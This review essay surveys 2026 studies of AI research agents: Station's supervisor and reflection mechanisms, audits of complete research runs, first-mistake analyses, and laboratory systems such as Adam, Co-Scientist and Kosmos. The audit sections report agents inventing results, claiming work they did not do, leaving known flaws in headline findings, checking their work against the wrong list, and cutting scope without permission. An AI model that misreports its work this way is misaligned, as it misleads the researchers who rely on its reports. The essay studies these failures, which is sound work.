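Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, use "streetlight effect" for the tendency of research agents to drift towards questions that are easy to investigate and then justify them as important. Open-ended tasks make this more likely because they have no score that would reveal the drift.

Their system, Station, is a simulated research community. Six agents, running on three companies' models, choose their own directions, run experiments, write to one another and publish papers that the others can cite. Time passes in ticks, and in each tick every agent receives one update and gives one response. For open-ended work, Du and Chung added two mechanisms:

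- A Supervisor, which is one of the agents, requires a proposal from each of the others and holds them to it for at least 60 ticks. It checks on them regularly and rejects nearly all requests to change direction early. It can't run experiments or suggest directions of its own.
- Every 50 ticks, each agent stops for what Du and Chung call Meta Reflection. GPT-5.5 temporarily takes over and reviews the agent's work as an outside human expert would. Depending on the prompt, it might ask whether the agent changes direction too quickly, or draw up a 60-tick plan with milestones and fallback experiments.

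Du and Chung tested Station on the questions behind three recent ICLR papers. They withheld the papers, blocked internet access and counted how many of each paper's findings the agents rediscovered with supporting evidence. The three questions were whether an AI that plays a box-pushing puzzle plans ahead internally, whether a language model's outputs share a simple hidden structure, and how recurrent neural networks, which process inputs one step at a time, keep track of time.

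For comparison, they ran AI Scientist-v2 and OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a lead agent delegates tasks to others. They ran each system three times per question.

| Share of findings recovered | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, with three different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle-playing AI (11 findings) | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in language-model outputs (12 findings) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
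| Time in recurrent networks (10 findings) | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

GPT-5.5 graded the reports by answering yes or no for each finding, which suits model judges better than assigning scores. One of the puzzle paper's authors graded six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64 of 66 judgements.

Some of the models may have been trained on the papers, but the rival systems used the same models and still missed most of the findings, so memorization alone can't explain Station's lead. Chung also co-authored the puzzle paper, which could have influenced how he and Du set up that task, though they fixed the list of findings before running Station.

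### Early choices and missing explanations

On the puzzle task, the rival systems went wrong near the start. Researchers look for plans inside a neural network by training a probe, a small program for detecting a particular concept in the network's internal activity. They can then track how that concept changes as the network computes, and alter it to see whether the network behaves differently, but these methods depend on choosing the right concept.

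According to Du and Chung, the rival agents chose unsuitable things to probe for. For example, a probe for only the next move might work perfectly but reveal nothing about a plan several moves long, leaving later experiments with nothing useful to track or alter. The rivals recovered some of the findings about probes, almost none about how plans form, and none about changing them. This is direct evidence that a poor early decision can limit a whole study, although it comes from Du and Chung's reading of the records rather than from an experiment that corrected the choice.

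AI Scientist-v2 may also have been poorly suited to these questions. Its stages suit building a method, tuning it and then removing parts of it, while all three papers are about how something works.

Station's agents found suitable concepts and recovered 99% of the findings about probes, but only 60% of those about using probes to change behaviour. They did not discover that the puzzle-playing AI plans both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In the language-model task, they found the hidden structure in every run but recovered only 18.5% of the findings about using it to predict or generate text. In general, they missed deeper explanations that build on earlier results.

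The third task shows the streetlight effect most clearly. Agents spent much of their time improving the networks' memory, which is easy to score, and less time explaining how the networks forget. They recovered only 7% of the findings about abrupt forgetting. The Supervisor didn't prevent this, because improving memory was a legitimate direction and the agents were sticking to it. An author of the puzzle paper also rated 24 of Station's proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them one or two points out of five, usually because they concerned minor details that would reveal little about the main question.

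Du and Chung also gave Station two questions without a hidden paper. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preferences, such as a liking for cats, by training on unrelated text like lists of numbers. Station's agents found that the effect was strongest at intermediate values of rank, a setting that limits how much training can change the model. Human researchers independently reported the same pattern. Later work found that the pattern disappears with enough data and a learning rate adjusted to each rank, so both groups had missed an important control.

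On the other question, agents found a simple change that reduced errors in describing images, raising one model's score from 28 to 35 out of 40. When Du and Chung tested the change on 1,000 new examples, that model improved by only 0.8 percentage points, though another model improved by 12.7 points.

### How much of Station's lead comes from planning

Du and Chung removed both mechanisms and repeated the puzzle task three times. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, with a marked drop in findings about changing the AI's behaviour. Agents without the mechanisms kept probing for more concepts instead of using the ones they had found.

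But 57.9% is still three times the best rival's 19.2%, so the two mechanisms account for only about a third of Station's lead on this task, and the rest comes from other parts of the system.

Extra computation is unlikely to explain Station's advantage. Du and Chung gave every competing system at least roughly as much experiment time as Station had on average. After 100 of its 300 ticks, Station had recovered 72.4% of the puzzle findings. By then it had written about as much text as Codex Multiagent-v2 did in a full run, while using less experiment time.

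Variety among the agents could explain much more of Station's advantage. Station mixes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while each rival run used one company's model for the research. Independent agents are also less likely to all make the same bad choice at the start, and on the puzzle task one agent's good choice of concept could help every agent that read about it. Du and Chung acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of mixed models, decentralised choice and the general workflow. Running Station with six copies of one model would be a good first step towards separating them.

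It is also unclear how the two mechanisms helped. Projects lasted an average of 67.0 ticks with them and 55.5 without, but a rule against changing direction will lengthen projects whether or not it improves them. Agents deepened or checked their existing work after 71.7% of reflections, but there is no figure for comparable moments without a reflection. One agent clearly benefited. It had been studying how the puzzle-playing AI represents walls, which has little to do with planning. After a reflection, it applied the same method to the movable boxes and began to learn how the AI plans.

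Long persistence seems less important than the design suggests. The Supervisor can't begin until the first agents finish a 20-tick settling-in period, so those agents could complete at most one 60-tick commitment by tick 100. By then, Station's average recovery across the three questions was already 61.2%, and the remaining 200 ticks added only 1.5 percentage points.

The proposals are also looser than the research plans in Idea2Plan. An agent has to give a direction, explain why a human researcher would care, cite related work and provide a rough timetable. It doesn't have to list rival hypotheses or controls, and the Supervisor is told to approve most first proposals without much scrutiny. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of commitment combined with outside criticism than for the value of writing a detailed plan.

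### Tests that remove one component

*NanoResearch* (2026) comes closer to testing planning alone. Its developers removed the planning model from a system that also has a memory and a library of reusable skills. The score for completing the whole process fell from 1.000 to 0.835, novelty from 4.96 to 3.53, and experimental performance from 0.684 to 0.642. No other single removal lowered any of these scores as much.

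That is evidence in favour of planning, but the other results make it hard to interpret. A version with only the memory scored 0.968 for completion and one with only the skill library scored 0.943, both higher than the version with everything except the planner. Either the remaining parts interfere with one another when no planner coordinates them, or the scores vary a lot between runs. If the parts do interfere, the planner's value depends on the rest of the system, and a simpler agent might not need one.

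*AutoScientists* (2026) also reports effects that depend on the task. Its developers removed one component at a time, such as guided proposals, feedback between agents, team reorganisation or the shared record of experiments, and kept the model, starting program and experiment budget fixed. The full system did best on all four tasks, but the most damaging removal varied by task. Making the agents work independently hurt most on a task about communication between cells, where the main score fell from 0.924 to 0.435. In *The Agentic Scientist*, sharing conclusions made no significant difference to the final score, so a result from one system and task may not hold for another.

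### When to commit and when to change direction

Station requires agents to stay within an approved direction, while MatHarness helped its agent revise the plan six times. The two approaches are largely compatible, because a Station agent can still abandon a hypothesis or redesign an experiment at any time within its direction. The long-document team could likewise commit to finding out why accuracy falls without assuming that length is the cause.

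Commitment helps when the first experiments on a good question fail for uninteresting reasons, such as a bug or a badly chosen setting. An agent that abandons its question after every failure will mostly finish easy projects. But the Supervisor's rule allows an early change only when continuing is practically impossible, so an agent that learns its question isn't worth answering must keep working on it until the 60 ticks are up. On the puzzle task, the rule would also have kept the rivals working within their direction, and it could have helped them only if they used the time to reconsider their choice of concept.

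Some developers want a person's judgement to decide which research directions an agent pursues. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that an agent can't determine from a performance score which direction to abandon, and that without outside guidance it tends to keep making small refinements to its best result. The paper's system, which studies navigation by four-legged robots, refers every decision about direction to a program that stores one researcher's preferences.

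A strict rule is less risky in Station because several agents work at once. If one commits to a poor question, that agent loses a fifth of the run while the others continue. A single agent running month-long experiments could spend most of its budget on a poor question before the rule allowed it to stop.

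## Audits of complete research runs

Comparisons of agent designs mostly score the final output. To find out where a study went wrong, someone has to read the whole run, including the code, data and logs. Several groups did this in 2026. They found a lot of bad planning, but even more cases in which agents reported work they hadn't done, or identified a serious flaw but didn't fix it.

### Eight hundred runs and 45 ways to fail

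*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026) presents the largest audit, AutoResearchEval, which turns 100 published papers from fields as different as medicine and geophysics into research tasks. An agent receives the accepted background and an open question, but not the paper's method or findings. One question is whether ground temperature is a fair substitute for air temperature in studies of cities. Seventy of the tasks are open-ended and 30 are metric-guided. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task, with about four hours per attempt, for a total of 800 runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but none of the best models of late 2026.

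Experts read complete runs, wrote down what went wrong and grouped the failures into 45 patterns. A judging agent, running on Claude Opus 5, then audited all 800 runs. It had to support each fault with evidence, such as a line in a log, and it could open the files an agent had produced and rerun calculations. It needed this access because many faults don't show in the final report, which may clearly describe a method that the code doesn't follow.

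To check the judge, three experts labelled 50 of the runs. They refined the definitions over five rounds until their agreement with one another reached a kappa of 0.85. The judge agreed with the experts at 0.75 on individual patterns and 0.83 on four broad root causes. Opus 5, given only the transcript and a single call, reached 0.53 and 0.62.

The agreement is good, but the failure rates may still be overstated. An automatic checker normally rejected any audit that listed fewer than 28 faults, and it also set a minimum for each stage of the research. After a rejection, the judge had to find at least five more faults. It therefore had to keep looking for faults even when a run was fairly good. Because the experts worked from the same rubric, their agreement with the judge can't rule out inflated counts.

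### Plans that could not answer the question

The judge recorded 12,712 established failures, or about 16 per run. These are the main ones that concern planning:

| Planning failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Measuring something that doesn't reflect the research objective | 68.1% |
| Running experiments that don't test the stated hypothesis | 52.5% |
| Setting a condition for disproof that the results could never meet | 44.6% |
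| Considering too narrow a range of hypotheses | 23.0% |
| Persisting with a dead end instead of re-planning | 20.2% |
| Underestimating the time, computing power or difficulty involved | 9.9% |

One study required a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event such as heart disease occurs in different groups. The agent simulated whether each patient had the event, but not when, so no analysis of those data could have produced a hazard ratio.

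Another agent hypothesized that research combining three technologies was still an emerging field. The instructions had told every agent to say what result would prove its hypothesis wrong. This agent said it would give up its hypothesis only if more than half of the papers in its collection covered all three technologies and formed a mature discipline. Fewer than 1% of the papers covered all three, so that result was impossible from the start.

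The figure for narrow hypotheses is probably too low. The judge found a partial case of this failure in another 39% of runs. The instructions also required each agent to name at least one other approach, which would hide some of the problem. A hypothesis that the agent never thought of also leaves nothing in the files for a judge to find. In the simulated worlds of *Unsatz*, where Ji and colleagues knew the true equations, missing hypotheses were the main weakness.

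The figure for unsuitable measures is probably too high. In one published example, an agent studying digital technology in small firms measured gaps in adoption between firms of different sizes. The judge counted this as a failure because the original paper had measured prediction error. But the task gave only the background and the open question, so the agent had to guess the paper's measure, a weakness that Idea2Plan's rubrics share.

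Planning failures varied little between models. Experiments that didn't test the hypothesis appeared in 46% of Opus 4.8's runs and 60% of GPT-5-mini's, with the other models in between. Invented results varied far more, from 3% of runs for the two Claude models to 36% for Qwen3.7-Max. Either the stronger models invented results much less often without planning much better, or the judge's quotas made the differences in planning failures look smaller than they were.

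### Flaws that agents found and left in place

The most common pattern, found in 82.5% of runs, is that the agent identifies a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and then reports its conclusion unchanged. One agent, comparing methods for predicting the energy use of heating and cooling systems, reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. The network had learned so little that its predictions were hardly better than always guessing the average. The agent recognised this in its review and called the headline finding "uninterpretable". Retraining the network or adding a simple baseline would have taken little work, but the agent did neither and opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

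The instructions may explain part of this. Each agent had to reread its report as a sceptical reviewer, append a review that named the weakest point, say what evidence would change the verdict, and hedge honestly in the conclusion. It didn't have to fix anything, so an agent that followed the instructions literally would name a flaw and stop. The team didn't test the effect of adding one sentence that required a revision, which would have been easy and very informative.

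The audit procedure also made the judge more likely to report this pattern. The judge had explicit instructions to look for flaws that an agent had named but not corrected. It also normally had to find at least three faults in the self-review stage, where only four of the six possible patterns were at all common.

Even so, agents do seem to find flaws and then fail to correct them. Opus 4.8 gave its work a superficial review in only 18% of runs, compared with 60% for GPT-5-mini, but the two left known flaws uncorrected about equally often (84% and 87%). Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate of uncorrected flaws, at 60%, but more than half of its reviews were superficial, so it may have found fewer flaws in the first place.

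Engineering faults made up only 7.9% of all failures, but they still affected many runs. About a quarter of runs had unhandled errors or unstable calculations, and a quarter delivered broken or incomplete files. One agent did a competent study of chemical reactions but scored zero because its results file was missing some brackets.

### Improving the wrong sub-problem

One of the audited runs shows in numbers how an agent can see its main problem and work on something else. The task was to recover hidden physical quantities from the solutions of differential equations, and it had six sub-problems. Each sub-problem's score measured the improvement over a published method, and the overall score was the average of the six. After the agent's fourth attempt, the scores were

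(0.93 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.38 − 2.38 − 12.1) / 6 ≈ −2.03

The −12.1 came from a sub-problem on fluid flow through a porous material. The agent wrote in its log that this was the dominant term and made one more attempt at it, then decided the data were too limited. It spent its remaining effort on raising the 0.38 to 0.79, although it already beat the published method there. This added 0.41 / 6 ≈ 0.07 to the overall score. Halving the deficit on porous flow would have added 6.05 / 6 ≈ 1.0, nearly fifteen times as much.

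The agent may have been right about the data. Its earlier attempts had already raised the porous flow score from −56.5, so it hadn't neglected the problem, and further progress may have been impossible. But it had a second weak sub-problem, at −2.38, and it wrongly logged this as a success even though the score never changed in seven attempts. Matching the published method there would have added about 0.40 to the overall score, almost six times what the agent gained. An agent can't set sensible priorities if it misreads its own results, so recording them accurately might have helped this run as much as better judgement.

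The audit team classified this case under missing baselines and ablations, but the problem was poor re-planning, so a count of the planning patterns would not include it.

### Fifteen directions set by scientists

AutoResearchEval's tasks come from finished papers, so their questions already had answers. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on research directions that nobody was known to have pursued. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good study would have to meet. One follow-up is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before it gives the wrong answer.

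The agent received the original paper with its code and data, and all of the conditions. It had no time limit, and if it stopped early, the researchers relaunched it up to five times to review and continue its work. To pass, a submission had to be honest, complete, and up to the scientist's standard. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times against detailed rubrics.

None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity test.

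| Model | Integrity items passed | Other rubric items passed | Submissions with no integrity failures, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 |
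| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 |

In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't. Only one submission, from GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete, and it still fell short of the scientist's standard.

The total of zero makes the agents look worse than they are, because a submission fails if it misses a single item. If a rubric had only 20 items and GPT-6 Astra passed each independently at its average rate of 83.6%, it would pass them all about 3% of the time, just as small errors compound in a long study. Also, many of the failed items were about record-keeping. Some 128 submissions lacked required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, while 83 missed a scientific target.

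Some of those targets may be impossible for anyone to meet. Several directions require a method that beats an existing one, and nobody knows whether such a method exists because the work hasn't been done. It would help to have a few graduate students attempt the same directions under the same rules.

Scientists also read some of the AI papers without knowing which model had written them. The automatic judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms that a paper had not met its direction. The rubrics covered 75% of their criticisms of scientific quality or impact, and the judge agreed with 64% of those. This shows that the judge catches most of the faults that scientists care about, but it doesn't show whether the judge also fails papers for things they would overlook. The scientists read papers only from Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, not from GPT-6 Astra, which graded its own submissions.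 Astra's lead therefore needs to be checked by another judge.

Newer models did much better, though. Opus 5.5 had four submissions that passed the integrity test, up from none for Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra had 11, up from six for GPT-5.6 Sol. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* predicted that stronger models would probably still make unsupported claims, because agents already have the files they need to check their reports but don't compare the two. These results suggest that the prediction was too pessimistic, at least when the task states the rules of conduct as clearly as this one did.

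### Lenient checking, too little backtracking and reduced scope

Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs to see why agents fell short despite clear conditions and unlimited time. They found three recurring habits, and these are clearest in the long-document study, which had 400 questions and four versions of each document.

| Habit | How it might look in the long-document study | Runs, out of 64 |
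|---|---|---|
| Lenient checking | Confirming that all 1,600 answers exist, but not that the filler is neutral | 58 |
| Too little backtracking | Finding misleading passages in the filler and listing them as a limitation instead of replacing them | 34 |
| Reducing the scope without permission | Dropping the version that has both filler and distracting passages | 21 |

They drew the 64 from a pool of 105 submissions, so these figures may not describe the newest agents well.

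In one of the quantum-computing studies, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings. The program it wrote to launch the experiments included those families at only one setting. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had run, but that program took its list of experiments from the first. The check showed 41 out of 41 runs complete, and the agent trusted that result in every later review, even though four planned experiments had never started. The research plan was sound, but the agent checked its work against the launch program's list instead of the plan.

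GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is more debatable. The agent was developing a new way to model the forces between atoms. Its method beat the old one in one comparison but lost in another, needed more training data than the target allowed, and did worse on all three additional metals. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent reported these shortcomings and finished the paper. A scientist might well do the same, and the literature would be better if more people published negative results. Lee and colleagues object that the agent stopped pursuing the objective even though it had no deadline. GPT-5.6 Sol's median run lasted only 2.9 hours.

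More time might not have helped. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the longest median run, at 19.5 hours, but was among the weakest agents. When Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent on different directions, longer runs scored no better. Harder directions probably take longer, which could hide a benefit from extra time, but there is no sign that agents used the extra hours well.

Trehan and Chopra (2026) report similar problems in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a first-hand account from January of four attempts to produce machine learning papers with a chain of six agents. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper, which a venue for AI-written research accepted. Recurring problems included drifting from the intended method when it proved hard to implement and declaring success despite obvious failures. Trehan and Chopra also list weak experimental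 design, which is a planning fault in the narrow sense. Four attempts are too few to show how common these problems are, but a small team did encounter them with a different system and older models.

### The first mistake in a long run

If agents rarely go back, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (September 2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. Most runs involved operating a computer through a text terminal or repairing software, and only 102 were scientific analyses.

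After their first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of cases. In 38.5% of cases, they never noticed the mistake. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message. About 46% of first mistakes were errors of reasoning or planning, where planning means choosing the steps of a computing task, not designing a study.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In the software runs, 3% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those that followed a wrong one. Decisions in a long run are not independent, so avoiding or repairing the first mistake matters more than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

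The recovery rate varied widely between kinds of work. Agents repairing software overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests exposed errors they had missed. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. In the few scientific runs, agents did poorly at both noticing and repairing mistakes. Rahman and colleagues describe these contrasts as directional, and the tasks also differ in difficulty. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it is a bad sign for research agents, whose mistakes seldom trigger an error message.

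Models also have trouble finding where a run went wrong. The best of six judges identified the exact first mistake in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed terminal runs. In the scientific runs, which were much shorter, the best judge identified it in 63% of failures. About 43% of all failed runs had no single turning point.

Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to locate mistakes, and used it to choose the most promising of several finished attempts at each task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of terminal tasks, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on a set of tasks in biology, a field the model had not been trained on. The gains are useful, but choosing the best of several attempts is easier than repairing a bad one, and it requires running all of them.

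### The case for one missing loop

AutoResearchEval attributes nearly all of the failures it found to agents' lack of a "metacognitive loop", meaning that they don't compare what they have written with what they found, revise it when it doesn't hold up, or ask whether their approach was sound. The paper attributes this lack to the models rather than the harnesses because all eight combinations of model and harness failed in similar ways.

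The missing loop fits the energy study very well, because the agent there had all the knowledge it needed but didn't use it. But it is too broad to be of much use as an explanation of most failures, since almost any mistake in a finished report can be described as a failure to catch that mistake. It covers three of the team's four root causes, which account for 92.1% of recorded failures and include invented citations and thin literature searches. Testing the idea would require adding the loop and seeing which failures disappeared.

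The counts can't settle the question either, because a frequent failure isn't necessarily an important cause. In the hazard-ratio study, one bad planning decision could lead to an unsupported conclusion, an overclaim in the abstract and an ignored warning in the review. A count would show one planning failure and three later ones, although a better plan would have prevented all four. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that a model judge would often struggle to tell which failure came first.

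The 82.5% figure, on which the claim most depends, is also among the less reliable results. It comes from labels that require a judgement about an agent's reasoning, which the team say are less reliable than labels tied to a file or a log. They report the judge's accuracy only as an average over all patterns. They also cannot separate the effects of the models from those of the harnesses, because no model ran in more than one harness and six of the eight ran in the same one. The contrast between software and terminal tasks suggests that an agent's surroundings matter a lot, since agents recovered far more often when tests caught their mistakes.

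Poor checking and inaccurate reporting seem to have limited most of the agents in these audits more than poor planning did. The agents in *Into the Unknown* started with a research direction, a protocol and a list of conditions, so scientists had already done a good part of the planning. The agents still misdescribed their work in most submissions, and a better plan is of little use if readers can't trust the report of how the research went.

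That is less true of the newest models. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity test on 11 of 15 directions and met the scientists' standard on none. A smaller study from July had a similar result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents made no substantial progress on either question, but engineering clearly wasn't what held them back, since they completed all of it without help. The study covered only two cases, and the original papers' authors, who graded the work, may have been slow to see merit in an approach unlike their own.

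Checking should be the easier problem to fix. AutoResearchEval points out that a harness could refuse to accept a report until the agent had dealt with every flaw it found in its own review. Station's pauses for outside criticism are a milder version of this. Such a rule can't flag a hypothesis the agent never considered. If developers add stricter checks, agents will probably produce fewer false claims and more honest reports of studies that didn't answer their question.

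## Reports from laboratories and AI developers

The audited agents worked on tasks designed to test them. Laboratories and AI companies also publish reports on systems that do research for its results, and laboratory tests have supported findings from some of these systems. People chose the research question in all the laboratory cases below. The reports rarely include comparisons that show how much the system's planning contributed.

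### Adam, a robot scientist without a language model

Ross King and colleagues built the robot scientist Adam in the 2000s to study baker's yeast. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Adam stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that could tell the hypotheses apart, and ran them with laboratory robots. It then used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis. The review calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously.

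Biologists knew that yeast makes certain enzymes but not which genes encode them, and King's team used Adam to look for those genes. Adam proposed candidates by looking for similar genes in other organisms. It then compared how yeast grew with and without each candidate gene when particular nutrients were present. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), King and colleagues reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Its experiments supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence, and the team confirmed some of the conclusions by hand.

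In an earlier experiment, published in *Nature* in 2004, the group had the robot rediscover the functions of genes in a part of yeast metabolism that biologists already understood. Weighing each experiment's price against how well it would separate the remaining hypotheses cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. This is unusually direct evidence for the value of planning in a real laboratory, because only the rule for choosing experiments changed. But the robot had a nearly complete logical model of the system, so it didn't face the problem of a missing hypothesis.

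A second robot scientist, Eve, looked for drugs. According to *Genesis* (2024), from the same group, an economic model showed that Eve's method of selecting compounds would outperform standard drug screening. Eve's most important discovery was that triclosan, an ingredient in some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites, including drug-resistant forms of the enzyme.

### The Chalmers yeast system

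In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a successor that combines this approach with language models. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe the procedure:

1. People define the scope, including the organism, the kinds of fact the system may use and what the laboratory can measure.
2. A program searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns, for example in the genes whose loss makes cells sensitive to lithium. A statistical model links these patterns to the amounts of amino acids inside the cells. Together they produced 1,933 hypotheses.
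3. For each amino acid under study, the system selects the hypothesis with the largest weight in the statistical model. It also picks a different amino acid as a negative control, which should not have the predicted effect.
4. Language-model agents design the experiment and turn it into instructions for the machines.
5. Robots grow the yeast and prepare the samples, and programs analyse the results. People prepare solutions, move some plates and files between machines, and check that the proposed experiments are safe.

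The language models therefore designed experiments but didn't form the initial hypotheses. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that rule-based programs could have replaced the models in some steps, although writing those programs would have taken time and expertise. The models also did poorly on hypotheses that combined several conditions, and sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong.

The study tested nine hypotheses. A typical one was that extra arginine would make yeast less resistant to caffeine. Resistance changed as predicted in three cases, changed in the opposite direction in three and showed no clear change in three. When there was an effect, the system predicted its direction correctly half of the time. This is the rate expected by chance, but nine cases are too few to show that the system was no better than chance.

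Only the predictions of the arginine hypothesis held at every step. Arginine built up inside the cells, arginine and caffeine together slowed growth more than their separate effects would explain, and the control amino acid had a smaller effect. As predicted, glutamate made cells more sensitive to another chemical, spermine, but it didn't build up inside them. Brunnsåker and colleagues suspect that a substance the cells make from glutamate caused the sensitivity.

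Several of these interactions were new to science, but they may not have been hard to find. In all seven first-round experiments, the control amino acid also had a statistically significant effect. In one, it almost cancelled the harm from formic acid, while the amino acid under test helped only a little. If nutrients often change how yeast copes with stress, a system that picked pairs of nutrients and chemicals at random would also make discoveries. The study didn't include a comparison with random selection.

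The system re-planned after a prediction failed. It had predicted that glutamate would make yeast cells less resistant to formic acid, but the cells became more resistant. A statistical model then used measurements from that experiment to rank other substances by how strongly they predicted growth under formic acid. The system chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked substance available in the laboratory, and a new experiment confirmed that it partly protected the cells. Formic acid and aminoadipate are each highly toxic to yeast, which may have distorted the measured interaction.

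For another hypothesis, about proline and formic acid, the system found that it already had the data because proline had served as a control in an earlier experiment. The data didn't support the hypothesis, so another run was unnecessary.

Adam was more selective about experiments than its successor, the Chalmers system, which tests the hypothesis with the strongest statistical association, whether or not that experiment would be the most informative. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that scaling up will require choosing hypotheses by how much information each run would yield. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) quotes King as saying that human scientists remain essential for setting research priorities.

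### Co-Scientist's tournament of ideas

Google introduced Co-Scientist in February 2025 with the paper *Towards an AI co-scientist*. A scientist describes a research goal, and agents built on Google's Gemini models generate hypotheses by reading papers and simulating debates between experts. Other agents review the hypotheses and remove near-duplicates. A model then compares the hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner from each, sometimes after another simulated debate. The system revises or combines the winners and feeds recurring criticisms into the next round.

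The results of these contests determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, a measure that comes from chess. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has rating R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. The winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more after an upset.

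These ratings don't depend on experimental results. Google found that higher-rated answers were more often correct on difficult science questions with known answers, which is encouraging. But experts' scores for untested ideas poorly predicted results in the human execution study, and a model judge could make similar mistakes.

The few laboratory results were promising. Researchers at Stanford asked Co-Scientist for new ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It suggested three kinds of protein to target, and drugs against two of them reduced signs of scarring in small samples of lab-grown human liver tissue. People chose the disease, ran the tests and decided what to do next.

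In another case, microbiologists at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not published it. The DNA uses tails from different viruses to get into new hosts, and Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first after two days. The test shows that Co-Scientist could find a good hypothesis for a well-chosen question. But the researchers knew the answer when they framed the question, and their earlier publications contained useful clues.

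Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026) reports that the August 2026 version of Google's system now plans experiments, operates laboratory equipment and writes papers. Google DeepMind says it validated the approach in three disciplines, with projects that included making new materials and developing an AI design for medical use.

### Robin and Kosmos

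Robin, which the nonprofit FutureHouse presented in May 2025, revised its proposals after seeing laboratory results. People asked it to find treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It then suggested a way to test this in cells and a list of drugs to try.

Researchers ran the tests, and Robin analysed the data. It then proposed a second round of drugs and a follow-up experiment to measure gene activity. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. The tests used cells in a dish, so they don't show that the drug would help patients.

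Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025. A scientist gives it an objective and a dataset, and its agents work in cycles for up to 12 hours, without running physical experiments. In each cycle, they analyse data and search the literature in parallel, then add what they find to a shared record that guides the next cycle.

Independent scientists checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was about 86% for statements about data analysis and 82% for those about the literature, but only 58% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. This is a serious weakness for planning, because a system that misreads its results may choose the wrong question for the next cycle. Three of the seven discoveries that Edison highlighted matched earlier human findings that Kosmos hadn't seen.

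### Who did what

| System | Question | Hypotheses | Experimental design | Running experiments | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | People | Adam | Adam, within one kind of growth test | Robots | Adam |
| Chalmers system | People set the scope | Logic program and statistical model | Language-model agents | Robots, with some help from people | The system, by fixed rules |
| Co-Scientist, 2025 | People | Co-Scientist | Mostly people | People | People |
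| Robin | People chose the disease | Robin | Robin in outline, people in detail | People | Robin proposed follow-ups |
| Kosmos | People supplied the objective and data | Kosmos | Kosmos, for data analysis only | Kosmos, on computers | Kosmos |

Other laboratory systems divide the work in a similar way. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the Virtual Lab, in which language-model agents with different roles held simulated meetings and designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some of them worked in laboratory tests. A person had set the agenda, fixed the scripts for the agents' tools and run the validation.

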